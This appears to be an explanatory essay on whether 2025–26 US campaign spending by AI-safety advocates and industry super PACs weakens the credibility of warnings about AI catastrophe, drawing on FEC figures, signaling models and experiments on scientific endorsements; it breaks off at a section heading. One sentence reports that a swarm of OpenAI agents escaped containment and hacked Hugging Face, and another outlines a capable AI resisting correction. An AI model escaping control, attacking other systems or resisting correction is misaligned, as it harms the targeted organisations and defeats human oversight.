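# Does electoral spending erode the credibility of warnings about AI catastrophe?

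## Who warns of AI catastrophe and who pays for elections

Since about 2023, many prominent AI researchers, several nonprofits and the heads of the largest AI companies have said publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death, humans losing control of AI, or harm on a similar scale. In 2025 and 2026, some of the same people began to fund election campaigns in the United States. Most of that money went to candidates in the November 2026 midterm elections who want stricter rules for AI companies. Investors and executives who want lighter rules were already funding their own candidates.

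A scientist who warns that AI might kill everyone is asking for a lot of trust, and may get less of it if they also pay for campaign ads. How serious this is depends partly on who gives the warnings, who gives the money, and how much the two groups overlap.

### The warnings and the people who make them

The best-known warning is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published in May 2023. It ranks the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. The heads of three of the companies that build the most advanced systems also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

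The argument behind the sentence is roughly that companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, but nobody yet has a reliable way to make such a system pursue the goals its makers intend. A very capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to resist correction, and people might not be able to stop it. Some of the signatories worry at least as much about people misusing AI, for instance to design a pathogen. Estimates of the danger vary widely. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him and Bengio, has called the idea preposterous.

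Among those who warn of AI catastrophe, independent scientists have the least obvious stake, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development, use the warnings to raise money but don't sell AI. People at AI companies are unusual in warning about a product they are building. Jan Leike, for example, co-led a safety team at OpenAI until he resigned in 2024, complaining that safety had lost out to products. He now leads alignment work at Anthropic.

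Warnings of this sort have also come from people who fund the campaign against strict AI rules. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, co-wrote a company post in May 2023 that cited the possibility of existential risk as a reason to govern superintelligence in advance. He has since become one of the campaign's largest donors.

### How money reaches an election

In the 2025–26 cycle, an individual could give up to $3,500 directly to a federal candidate for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. A company could not give candidates its own money, but it could run a political action committee (PAC) that collected money from employees and gave candidates limited sums. Campaigns must report the name and employer of anyone who gives more than $200.

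A super PAC may raise unlimited money, including from companies, and spend as much as it likes, but it may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees federal campaign money. It must also report each "independent expenditure", which is money it spends urging people to vote for or against a particular candidate.

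A 501(c)(4) group, named for a section of the tax code, is an advocacy nonprofit that may do some election work so long as politics is not its main purpose. It does not have to tell the public who its donors are. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* explains that when such a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC lists the nonprofit as its donor, and the nonprofit's own donors stay anonymous. This route is common. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, counted at least $1.9 billion in 2024 federal races from nonprofits and shell companies that did not disclose their donors. Because such donors are hidden, every total for AI money is a minimum, as Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (2026) points out for corporate spending in general.

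### Leading the Future

The industry-aligned network, Leading the Future, launched first, in August 2025, with more than $100 million in promised money. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* listed the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the search company Perplexity and the investor Ron Conway among the key backers. The consultants Josh Vlasto, a former adviser to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, and Zac Moffatt, a Republican digital strategist, lead the network. Both had held senior roles at Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and they copied its design.

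The main committee collects the money and passes it to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. Each of the two got $5 million in December 2025 and another $5 million in February 2026, according to Transformer's *Leading the Future*. Each got $10 million more in the spring, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. A fourth super PAC, Building the Future, appeared in mid-October to support candidates who favour data centres. The network also has a 501(c)(4) group, Build American AI, which campaigns against stricter regulation.

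The donors want a single federal law on AI that would preempt, or override, the stricter laws some states have passed. The ads rarely mention this. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) described the network's strategy as talking about whatever moves voters in a district, even if that meant leaving AI out altogether. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) found a Think Big ad saying that Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, had "fought back against MAGA". Another ad in her collection praised Chris Gober, a Texas Republican whom Leading the Future supported, as a "MAGA warrior".

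Four donors gave $75 million of the $75.5 million that the main committee had raised by the end of March 2026. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. The donors are easy to identify because they gave directly to the super PAC. OpenAI describes the Brockmans' gift as personal, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), and Brockman has said that being pro-AI does not mean opposing regulation.

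### Public First and Guardrails Alliance

Two former members of Congress, Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and Utah Republican Chris Stewart, founded the safety-aligned network a few months later in response to Leading the Future. Its main organisation is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) group, and it also includes three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC backs Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC backs Republicans, and Public First passes on nearly all the money it receives from donors.

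People who warn about AI are among the named donors to that third committee. Transformer's *Public First* reports that Amodei gave $1 million and that four other Anthropic employees, including Leike, each gave between $250,000 and just under $1 million. It also lists $500,000 from Michael Cohen, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* arguing that governments should not let companies build certain highly capable planning agents. Anthropic staff gave about $3.2 million of the $3.9 million that the committee raised from individuals.

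Most of the network's money took the other route, however. Transformer's pages on the two party arms, *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*, show the nonprofit Public First Action as by far the largest donor to both. Excluding transfers among themselves, the three super PACs had raised about $29.7 million by the end of September 2026, roughly $24.3 million of it from Public First Action. The only donor the nonprofit has disclosed is Anthropic, which gave $20 million in February 2026 on condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections. Scripps News later reported that Anthropic had supplied half of an $80 million total, which would imply further gifts.

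Democratic organisers founded Guardrails Alliance, a much smaller super PAC, with support from tech workers. It campaigns for workers' rights as well as AI safety rules. It had nearly $400,000 in the bank at the end of June 2026, and had spent $285,000 that month on ads for Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and the author of an AI safety bill, according to Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures*. In the autumn it spent more opposing a California Democrat and a Montana Republican. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, gives more than $1 million for the two together, while Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* gives more than $1 million for each.

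### Raised and spent

Both large networks have announced totals well above what they have reported to the FEC. In *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, HR NEWS (2026) reported that Leading the Future claimed $125 million for its first months, while its main committee's filing showed $50.3 million. The rows below list announcements and filings separately. They also draw on Leading the Future's own filing (2026); Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which adds up the network's FEC reports; Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*; and a syndicated post-election story at NDTV Profit.

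| Network | Basis | What it counts | Amount | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Own claim | Raised, whole network | $125M | Second half of 2025 | HR NEWS |
| Leading the Future | Own claim | Committed | $140M | Early in the 2026 campaign | NDTV Profit |
| Leading the Future | FEC filing | Raised, main committee | $50.3M | 15 Aug to 31 Dec 2025 | Leading the Future |
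| Leading the Future | FEC filings | Raised, all its super PACs | $80.8M | To 22 Nov 2026 | Citation Needed |
| Leading the Future | FEC filings | Independent expenditures | $37.3M | To 22 Nov 2026 | Citation Needed |
| Leading the Future | Press figure, basis not given | Spent | At least $54M | Nov 2026 | NDTV Profit |
| Public First | Own claim | Raised | Over $80M | 30 June 2026 | Axios |
| Public First | Own claim | Spent | Over $63M | Nov 2026 | NDTV Profit |
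| Public First | FEC filings | Independent expenditures, Democratic arm | $18.5M | To 1 Dec 2026 | Transformer |
| Public First | FEC filings | Independent expenditures, Republican arm | $7.9M | To 1 Dec 2026 | Transformer |
| Guardrails Alliance | FEC filing | Cash on hand | Nearly $0.4M | 30 June 2026 | Axios |

Some of the gap has ordinary causes. Pledges can go unpaid, as when Brockman backed out of a second $25 million he had promised. The nonprofits' own budgets do not appear in the super PACs' reports. Independent expenditures in federal races also exclude spending on state contests, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on ads in the Florida governor's race, and transfers between committees, such as the $3 million that Public First gave to a group supporting Scott Wiener, a California candidate for Congress. But Public First's claim of $63 million exceeds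 its filings by almost $37 million, far more than items of that size can explain, and what makes up the rest is unclear. Imprecise press reports have added to the confusion. For example, *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) attributed Leading the Future's $125 million to official filings, but the main committee's report does not support that figure.

The filings show that the AI industry did not vastly outspend its opponents, at least in money that reached voters. Leading the Future reported $37.3 million in independent expenditures and Public First $26.4 million. A CNBC count to 20 October, which includes other safety-aligned groups, puts the safety side ahead by $39 million to $34 million. That count is rough, because its parts add up to about $5 million less than the total given in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, which summarises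 it. Leading the Future spread its money across 50 races, including about $8 million to defeat Bores, while Public First spent about $15 million, or 57 percent of its independent expenditures, supporting him.

Neither network is large compared with the biggest spenders in American politics. Fairshake spent $166 million in the same cycle, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

### Credibility with whom, and of what

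Credibility here means how far a listener moves towards a claim because this particular speaker makes it. In an invented example, a voter thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI causes a catastrophe this century, and raises her estimate to 15 percent after hearing a well-known scientist warn about it. Had she known that the scientist also funds a super PAC, she would have raised it only to 8 percent. Knowing about the spending would have reduced the warning's effect on her by seven percentage points. The comparison is between the same warning with and without the election money, so a change in public worry about AI cannot settle the question alone.

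Public worry about AI rose in 2026, but people can become more afraid of AI while trusting those who warn about it less. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI will do society more harm than good. Their worry may have come from a year of fights over data centres and from OpenAI's admission that a swarm of its agents had escaped containment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

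Electoral spending can damage a donor's reputation without making warnings about AI less credible. Brockman's donations drew heavy pushback from OpenAI's own employees after the Bores race, which hurt his standing as a donor. But an employee who objected to the donations would not necessarily conclude that superintelligence is less dangerous than Brockman had said in 2023. Similarly, someone could come to dislike Anthropic's role in politics and still believe Hinton. Conversely, a listener might think Amodei perfectly sincere but come to regard AI catastrophe as a campaign issue, something one side says about the other. Damage to a donor's reputation is more likely to make the warnings less credible if listeners see everyone who warns about AI as a single group.

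Audiences also learn about the money in different ways. Most voters will never read an FEC report. They see ads instead, and an ad that doesn't mention AI gives them no warning to disbelieve. Even Stewart's public case for Public First in June was about protecting children, American workers and technology that China might want, and didn't mention extinction. Voters are likely to connect the money with the warnings only when a news story or a rival campaign points out the link.

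Legislators and journalists know who the donors are because their jobs require it, but some draw no sharp line between the networks. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a watchdog's case study, adds Anthropic's gifts to those of Brockman and Andreessen, for a total of over $180 million from one "AI industry". Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, likewise reports on both networks as AI super PACs, though he notes that Public First supports tighter regulation. A reader of either piece could easily conclude that the warnings come from inside the industry. Legislators' votes are poor evidence of whether they find the warnings credible, because the money can change what they do without changing what they believe. A member of Congress who votes for an AI safety bill may have found the warnings convincing, or may just want Public First's help in her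 next primary.

Fellow experts are in a better position than either group because they can check the argument themselves. An AI researcher can read Leike's papers and already knows where he works. She learns little about whether his technical claims are right from the $600,000 he gave across three super PACs, but she does learn which policies he wants. She might reasonably start to discount his advice on legislation without changing her view of his research.

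## How spending changes what listeners infer about the speaker's motives

Most people who hear a warning about AI catastrophe can't check it as another researcher could, and learning about today's AI systems would not settle the matter for them. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract guests' arguments from Lex Fridman's podcast, then compared the optimists with the pessimists. On existential risk, the two sides disputed forecasts and causal claims but rarely current facts. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system, agree about the present state of the technology, and both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure, and voters can't look up the answer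 to either question.

A listener can form a view of the person giving the warning. Chaiken (1980) pointed out that listeners may go by something easy to see, such as who the speaker is, instead of working through the arguments. Wendy Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, assumed that people do this when a topic doesn't involve them much and they expect no consequences from their opinion. That probably describes most voters on AI catastrophe. A donation to a super PAC is easy to understand, so it may strongly affect their judgment once they hear about it.

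### How much a warning can convey by itself

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* defines cheap talk as communication that the listener can't verify and in which the speaker can lie without direct penalty. A warning about catastrophic risk is by itself close to cheap talk, although a scientist who turns out to be wrong may lose some reputation. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out when such talk can still inform the listener. In its model, the speaker knows something the listener doesn't, and the listener then takes an action that affects them both.

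In a standard version of the model, the danger is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The listener wants her response to match the danger exactly, while the speaker always wants a response 10 points stronger. If she took his numbers literally, he would add 10 to each, so she can't. The most he can credibly convey is whether the danger is above or below 30. If he wanted a response 25 or more points stronger than she does, he could convey nothing at all. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, a speaker can reveal everything when he wants exactly what the listener wants and nothing when their interests are directly opposed.

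Election spending can change how much a listener thinks her goals differ from the speaker's. A scientist who gives a large sum to elect candidates who favour strict rules shows her how badly he wants those rules. She may then wonder whether he overstates the danger, even if she thinks he is decent and has nothing to gain financially.

### An illustration with numbers

A warning's effect on a listener also depends on how likely she thinks the speaker was to give it anyway. The numbers in the following illustration are invented.

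A sincere speaker warns with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it isn't. An interested speaker warns in both cases, so his warning carries no information about the danger. He may be lying for profit or so committed to the cause that no evidence would stop him. Before hearing a warning, the listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the danger is real.

Suppose she is 80 percent sure that the speaker is sincere. If the danger is real, the probability that he warns her is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.92. If it isn't, the probability is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives her belief after the warning:

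(0.2 × 0.92) / (0.2 × 0.92 + 0.8 × 0.28) = 0.184 / 0.408 ≈ 45 percent

If she is only 50 percent sure of his sincerity, the same calculation gives about 30 percent.

A listener who thinks a speaker is 50 percent likely to be sincere learns that he has donated to a super PAC. If sincere speakers are three times as likely to donate as self-interested ones, the odds that he is sincere rise from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75 percent. If self-interested speakers are three times as likely to donate, the odds fall to 1:3, or 25 percent, and his warning hardly changes her view of the risk of AI catastrophe.

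| What the listener knows | Trust that the speaker is sincere | Belief in the danger after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| No donation, speaker she trusts | 80% | 45% |
| No donation, speaker she is unsure about | 50% | 30% |
| Unsure, then learns of a donation that sincere speakers are likelier to make | 75% | 42% |
| Unsure, then learns of a donation that interested speakers are likelier to make | 25% | 24% |

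Well-trusted speakers have more credibility to lose. If the listener began 80 percent sure that a speaker was disinterested, then learned of a donation that interested speakers were three times as likely as others to make, her trust would fall to 57 percent. Her belief after the warning would be 33 percent instead of 45. That 12-point drop is twice the drop for the speaker she was unsure about. An independent scientist therefore probably risks more by donating than an executive whom many listeners already distrust.

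The illustration treats the donation only as evidence about the speaker. But if sincere people donate mainly when they have good reason to think the danger is real, the donation is also some evidence of the danger.

### Which donors look sincere

The economic theory of costly signals helps explain who is likelier to donate. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) considers employers who can't see how productive an applicant is. Suppose productive workers are worth 2 to an employer and the rest are worth 1, and employers pay 2 to anyone with a certain amount of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Schooling takes the less productive workers twice as much effort. If the extra 1 in pay is worth the effort for productive workers but not for the others, only productive workers will get the required schooling. Employers can then identify them by their schooling, even if school taught them nothing.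 The signal works only because schooling is harder for the workers who would otherwise imitate the productive ones.

A million-dollar donation costs a sincere donor and a self-interested one the same amount, so any difference between them has to come from what they get in return. The donor's wealth matters too. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, studied speakers who combine cheap talk with a second message that is costly to falsify. As that cost approaches zero, his model approaches one with cheap talk alone. A warning accompanied by a donation is roughly this combination, so a donation that the donor would hardly miss should add little to the warning's credibility.

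Psychologists have tested the related idea that people believe a speaker more when he goes against his own interests. Wood's thesis describes an experiment she ran with Alice Eagly and Chaiken. Participants read about a town whose main company could either overhaul its waste disposal and risk its finances, or change gradually and risk permanently polluting the river. A lawyer running for mayor then argued for the environmental side in a speech. The researchers varied whether he had previously worked with industrial or environmental interests, and whether he was speaking to company workers or to environmentalists and tourism businesses.

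A candidate persuaded people more when his speech went against what his background or audience led them to expect. When a candidate with an environmental background gave the expected speech, participants thought he was sincere but had a distorted view of the facts, which the researchers called knowledge bias. When a candidate told environmentalists what they wanted to hear, participants thought he was insincere, which the researchers called reporting bias.

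A large donation can ease concerns about reporting bias, because people rarely give large sums to a cause they don't believe in unless they expect something in return. It doesn't address knowledge bias, because someone with a fixed idea may well give more than a careful scientist would. In the numerical illustration, such a donor counts as an interested speaker even if he is honest.

These results apply only partly to AI. The participants began with neutral opinions about the river, and Wood predicted that listeners would see a position very far from their own as biased, whoever took it. A voter who finds talk of extinction absurd may therefore give an AI company no extra credit for warning about its own products. Wood also cites an earlier experiment in which a speaker who said what people expected lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker about whom they had no expectations.

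A philanthropist with no investments in AI is probably the easiest donor to trust. He gains only the policy he wants, so listeners have little reason to think he invented the danger for profit, though they may still think he is wrong. If a philanthropist owns shares in an AI company, listeners have more reason to suspect a profit motive, much as they might with the company itself.

Companies' motives are harder to judge. Leading the Future's donors have a clear interest in its spending, because they want lighter rules and have invested in the firms that would benefit. Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action seems to go against its interests, since stricter rules would restrict it. But some listeners believe such rules would hurt its rivals more, so they see the gift as self-interested. Two listeners might both begin 50 percent sure that Anthropic is sincere. If one thinks the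 gift goes against its interests, she might raise her trust to 75 percent, while the other, who thinks it serves them, might lower his to 25 percent. After the same warning, she would put the danger at 42 percent and he would put it at 24 percent. A larger gift wouldn't resolve their disagreement about who gains from regulation.

Employees' gifts are stronger evidence of conviction than a company's because employees give their own money. Before his gift to Public First, Amodei had made only smaller political donations, such as $5,000 to a pro-Biden committee in 2020, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. He and the other donors on Anthropic's staff could lose money on any shares they hold if strict rules slowed the company down. But anyone who thinks the rules would help Anthropic will suspect these donors for the same reason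 they suspect the company. Knowledge bias is probably the bigger problem for employees, since they chose to work at a company that talks constantly about catastrophic risk and spend their days with colleagues who made the same choice.

### What voters do when they learn who paid

Most voters probably just notice that a rich person is paying for an ad and trust it a bit less. In an experiment reported in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain* (Dowling and Wichowsky, 2013), participants saw an attack ad from an unknown group. Those who also saw information about the group's donors were more supportive of the candidate under attack. *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (Ridout, Franz and Fowler, 2015) found that an attack ad from an unknown group worked better than a similar ad from a candidate, and that disclosing the donors removed the advantage. Groups with small donors did no better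 after disclosure than groups with large ones, which is a little surprising if voters are mainly worried about rich people buying influence.

Secrecy can be worse for a group than disclosure. Dowling and Wichowsky also had some participants read a news article about donors being kept secret, and this hurt the ad more than learning who the top donors were, according to Raw Story's *Disclosing donors hurts political attack ads but keeping them secret hurts worse* (2013). That is a problem for Public First Action, which has named only one of its donors. The format seems to matter, however. *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising* (Dowling, Fowler and colleagues, 2016) tested an ad attacking a fictional state senator on 2,020 online participants. In some versions a label at the end named the group's millionaire donors, and in others it said that the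 group did not disclose them. The secrecy label had little effect, perhaps because it was too subtle. Naming the donors made the ad somewhat less effective than it was with no label, but the difference was not reliable. Every version of the ad lowered the senator's favourability by more than one point on a five-point scale, so even the most effective label left most of the ad's effect in place.

Candidates can also lose support over money they didn't ask for. In *Voters Use Campaign Finance Transparency and Compliance Information* (2022), Abby Wood described two candidates in a fictional primary to 504 people. When participants learned that groups with anonymous donors supported one of them, her favourability fell from about 55 to 46. Her rival, who disclosed more than the law required, gained about 5 points. In a second experiment with 1,490 people, participants were about 6 percentage points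 more likely to vote for a candidate who discouraged support from anonymous donors than for one who accepted it. The effects were fairly stable whether or not participants agreed with the candidate's policies. Wood notes, however, that in general elections voters rely more on party membership than on campaign finance.

These experiments support the claim that voters discount a message when they learn about the money behind it, but they don't show how large the effect would be for a warning about AI. The donors in the 2016 experiment were fictional, so participants had no way to find out what they stood to gain. The messages were about candidates, not about a danger in the world, and none of the speakers was a scientist, though other researchers have studied that case directly. It is also unclear how long the damage lasts. Hovland and Weiss (1951) discussed the possibility that people who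 distrust a speaker discount his message at first but are more affected by it later, when they remember the message and have forgotten their doubts about him. If so, a single news story about a donation might do little lasting harm, but opponents who brought up the donation every week would keep reminding people of their doubts.

### Gladstone AI and Americans for AI Safety

A warning about AI and a super PAC were part of the same episode on 11 March 2024. That day, Gladstone AI, a four-person consulting firm, released *Defense in Depth*, a report on the risks of advanced AI. The State Department had commissioned it in late 2022 for $250,000, and the firm interviewed more than 200 people for it, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* and other coverage. TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI* broke the story and quoted the report's warning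 of an "extinction-level threat to the human species" in the worst case. On the report's title page, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) stated that the views were their own and not the government's.

Mark Beall, the third author, had been Gladstone's chief executive. VentureBeat reported that he had just left to run Americans for AI Safety, which he believed was the first AI safety super PAC. It launched the day the report came out. Beall founded it with Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican consultant, and said they had some initial money and planned to raise millions more for a national voter education campaign.

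VentureBeat's reporter found it strange that the super PAC launched alongside an apparently non-political report. Jeremie Harris, one of Beall's co-authors, replied that Gladstone had acted as a neutral source of technical analysis and had taken no outside funding. He said that Beall ran the super PAC independently and that Gladstone did not help choose its launch date. But Beall linked the two when he praised the report and added that "now, the real work begins."

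Beall was asking for donations rather than making one, which changes what listeners can infer about his motives. Leaving a chief executive's job to start a super PAC is a sacrifice, and people who really fear AI are more likely to make it than people who don't. But an alarming report with a government department's name on it is very useful to someone about to raise money to fight the danger it describes, so a suspicious reader could easily decide that the report was an advertisement. The State Department ordered the work more than a year before the super PAC launched, so it is hard to see how the super PAC's donors could have bought its conclusions. Beall may still have had his next job in mind while he was writing.

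The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* argued that the report seemed to have doubled as promotion for the super PAC. Much of the other criticism was unrelated to election money. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, endorsed a post that mocked the survey behind the report. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, objected to what he took to be its claim about open-source AI. *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024) mentioned the super PAC but also recorded praise for the report's policy recommendations. The super PAC gave critics an extra argument about motives, but the evidence consists of articles and posts, which don't show how many readers that argument persuaded.

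### Researchers who gave nothing

The Harrises did not run the super PAC, but the Daily Beast's charge applied to the whole report, so they came under suspicion too. The same article attacked RAND, a large policy research institute, and the government's AI Safety Institute for their links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members worried about AI. Some Democrats and Republicans had already demanded more transparency about those links. One critic quoted in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* complained of organisations "funded by the tech billionaires" who build the systems that supposedly threaten us with extinction. That complaint is about who funds the organisations, and critics could have made it without Beall's super PAC. The episode is therefore only weak evidence that election money spreads suspicion to people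 who had no part in it, although it shows that critics are willing to treat people who warn about AI as one group.

Whether suspicion of one speaker should spread to another depends on how likely the listener thinks they are to share a motive. In the invented example, suppose a donation has cut her trust in one speaker from 50 to 25 percent. She then hears a warning from a researcher who has donated nothing and whom she would also have trusted at 50 percent. If she thinks their motives are unrelated, his warning still brings her estimate of the risk to 30 percent. If she thinks there is an even chance that they share a motive, her trust in him falls to about 38 percent, and his warning brings her estimate to about 27 percent. If she is certain that they share a motive, her estimate ends up at 24 percent, the same as if he had made the donation himself.

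Election spending can do more damage when the listener hears warnings from several people. Suppose two speakers, each trusted at 50 percent, give the same warning and neither has donated. If their motives are unrelated, the two warnings together raise her estimate of the risk from 20 percent to about 43 percent. If she is certain that they are either both sincere or both self-interested, but doesn't know which, her estimate rises only to about 31 percent, barely higher than after a single warning. Much of the force of the 2023 statement on extinction comes from the number and variety of people who signed it. If election spending convinced the public that the signatories were one political faction, most of that force would disappear, even if nobody thought worse of any particular signatory.

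The listener would be mistaken to draw that conclusion from the donations alone. If a campaign donor pays a researcher's salary, the listener should take that into account. Having signed the same sentence as Amodei is much weaker evidence of a shared motive, especially since people who disagree about much else also signed it.

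## What experiments show about political acts and trust in experts

In October 2020, the editors of *Nature*, a leading scientific journal, endorsed Joe Biden for president. They criticised Donald Trump's handling of the COVID-19 pandemic and said they expected Biden to do better. An endorsement costs nothing, unlike funding a super PAC, but in both cases people whom the public knows as experts take a side in an election. Social scientists have measured how endorsements affect trust, and have also tested milder acts, such as backing a law or posting about politics online.

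### *Nature* and the 2020 election

Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, ran an online experiment with 4,260 American adults in the summer of 2021. He registered the design in advance, so he couldn't present a result he found afterwards as the one he had set out to test. Half the participants read a summary of *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden, with a screenshot from the journal's website, and the other half read a similar-looking message about its new visual design. Zhang compared the two groups separately for the 1,536 participants who preferred Trump and the 2,349 who preferred Biden.

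The table shows, in standard deviations, how much the endorsement message changed each group's answers. The standard deviation measures how widely answers vary across the sample. A fall of 0.85 is roughly the distance from the middle of a group to the edge of its bottom fifth.

| Outcome | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
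| Asked for *Nature*'s article on vaccines | −0.29 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |
| At least 90% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| Biden would have handled COVID better than Trump in 2020 | +0.06 | +0.04 |

Among Trump supporters, the first five falls are all unlikely to be due to chance. Among Biden supporters, only the gain of 0.11 is clearly more than noise. Trump supporters already rated *Nature* as less well informed than Biden supporters did, by 0.39 standard deviations, and the message widened that gap to about 1.35.

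People who tell a survey that they distrust the other side's experts sometimes listen to them anyway, so Zhang tested what participants chose to read. As the Delta variant was spreading, participants were offered articles about how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants. They could choose any, all or none of the sources, which were *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic and news websites. Of the Trump supporters who hadn't read about the endorsement, 37 percent asked for the *Nature* article. The share was 14 percentage points lower among those who had, so some people passed up health information from a source they would otherwise have used.

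The endorsement reduced trust most among people who hadn't expected it. Before showing either message, Zhang asked participants how likely they thought it was that *Nature* had endorsed anyone. Trump supporters who thought it wasn't likely at all lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had happened. We would expect this if people were learning something new about the journal, as in the earlier numerical illustration. It is harder to explain if the message simply put them in a partisan mood. This is another reason to think that an independent scientist risks more by donating than an AI executive does, since fewer people expect a scientist to donate.

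Zhang's climate question comes closest to measuring credibility itself. Participants read a quotation, attributed to *Nature*, saying that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Trump supporters who knew about the endorsement said they trusted *Nature* much less than those who didn't, but they were hardly less likely to accept the claim, and the small difference could be noise. This is weak reassurance for donors, because most Americans had probably made up their minds about climate change long before 2021, which left little for any speaker to change. Fewer people have settled views about AI catastrophe, so a loss of trust could matter more there.

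The endorsement also did very little for Biden. The editors had argued that he would handle a pandemic better and make better use of science, but participants who read the endorsement were not detectably more likely to believe either claim. Zhang concludes that such endorsements may have substantial downsides and little upside. The point about little upside doesn't apply to super PACs, because a donor to Public First doesn't need voters to admire him. His money pays for ads that may never mention him.

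### Does the damage spread to other scientists?

Trump supporters lost some trust in US scientists generally, but only about a sixth to a quarter as much as they lost in *Nature*. Zhang's two estimates of the loss of trust in scientists were 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations. Both are close to 0.15, roughly the smallest effect he had a good chance of detecting with the number of Trump supporters in his sample.

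Papadopolous, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, reanalyzed Zhang's data, including some he hadn't published. They reproduced nearly all his numbers and confirmed the large loss of trust in *Nature*. After further tests, they found weaker evidence that the loss had spread to scientists in general. Zhang warned that this spillover might not apply to less famous journals, because many people see *Nature* as representing science as a whole.

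*Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science* (Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) also supports spillover. It reports three preregistered experiments with 6,281 people. According to Pielke's *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, participants read about a journal's history and mission, and some also read excerpts from its real endorsement. The experiments covered five journals from the 2020 election and three from 2024. People who read the excerpts trusted science less as an institution and were more likely to think that scientists' personal values shape their findings. In the 2020 experiments, they were also more likely to believe conspiracy theories about COVID-19.

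Syropoulos and colleagues attribute the overall decline in trust mainly to moderates and conservatives, while liberals' trust barely changed. Zhang's experiment couldn't show how people outside the two camps reacted because he had dropped the 9 percent of his sample who wanted neither candidate. Pielke, who has argued against partisan advocacy by scientific institutions for more than 20 years, presents the new results as vindication. He distinguishes between individual scientists, who he thinks may reasonably choose to be advocates, and institutions that claim to serve everyone. Syropoulos and colleagues' experiments don't test that distinction.

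That distinction between individuals and institutions would separate Hinton from the Center for AI Safety. Amodei is harder to place because he gave his own money but runs Anthropic. If listeners treat his gift as the company's, calling it personal won't help much. None of these experiments varied whether the political act came from an individual or an institution.

These findings may not apply to AI, for two reasons. All the endorsements favoured Democrats or opposed Trump, whereas Public First supports candidates from both parties. Also, participants answered questions about trust immediately after learning about the endorsement, and Zhang didn't survey them again, so he couldn't tell how long the effect lasted.

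### Scientists who back a policy

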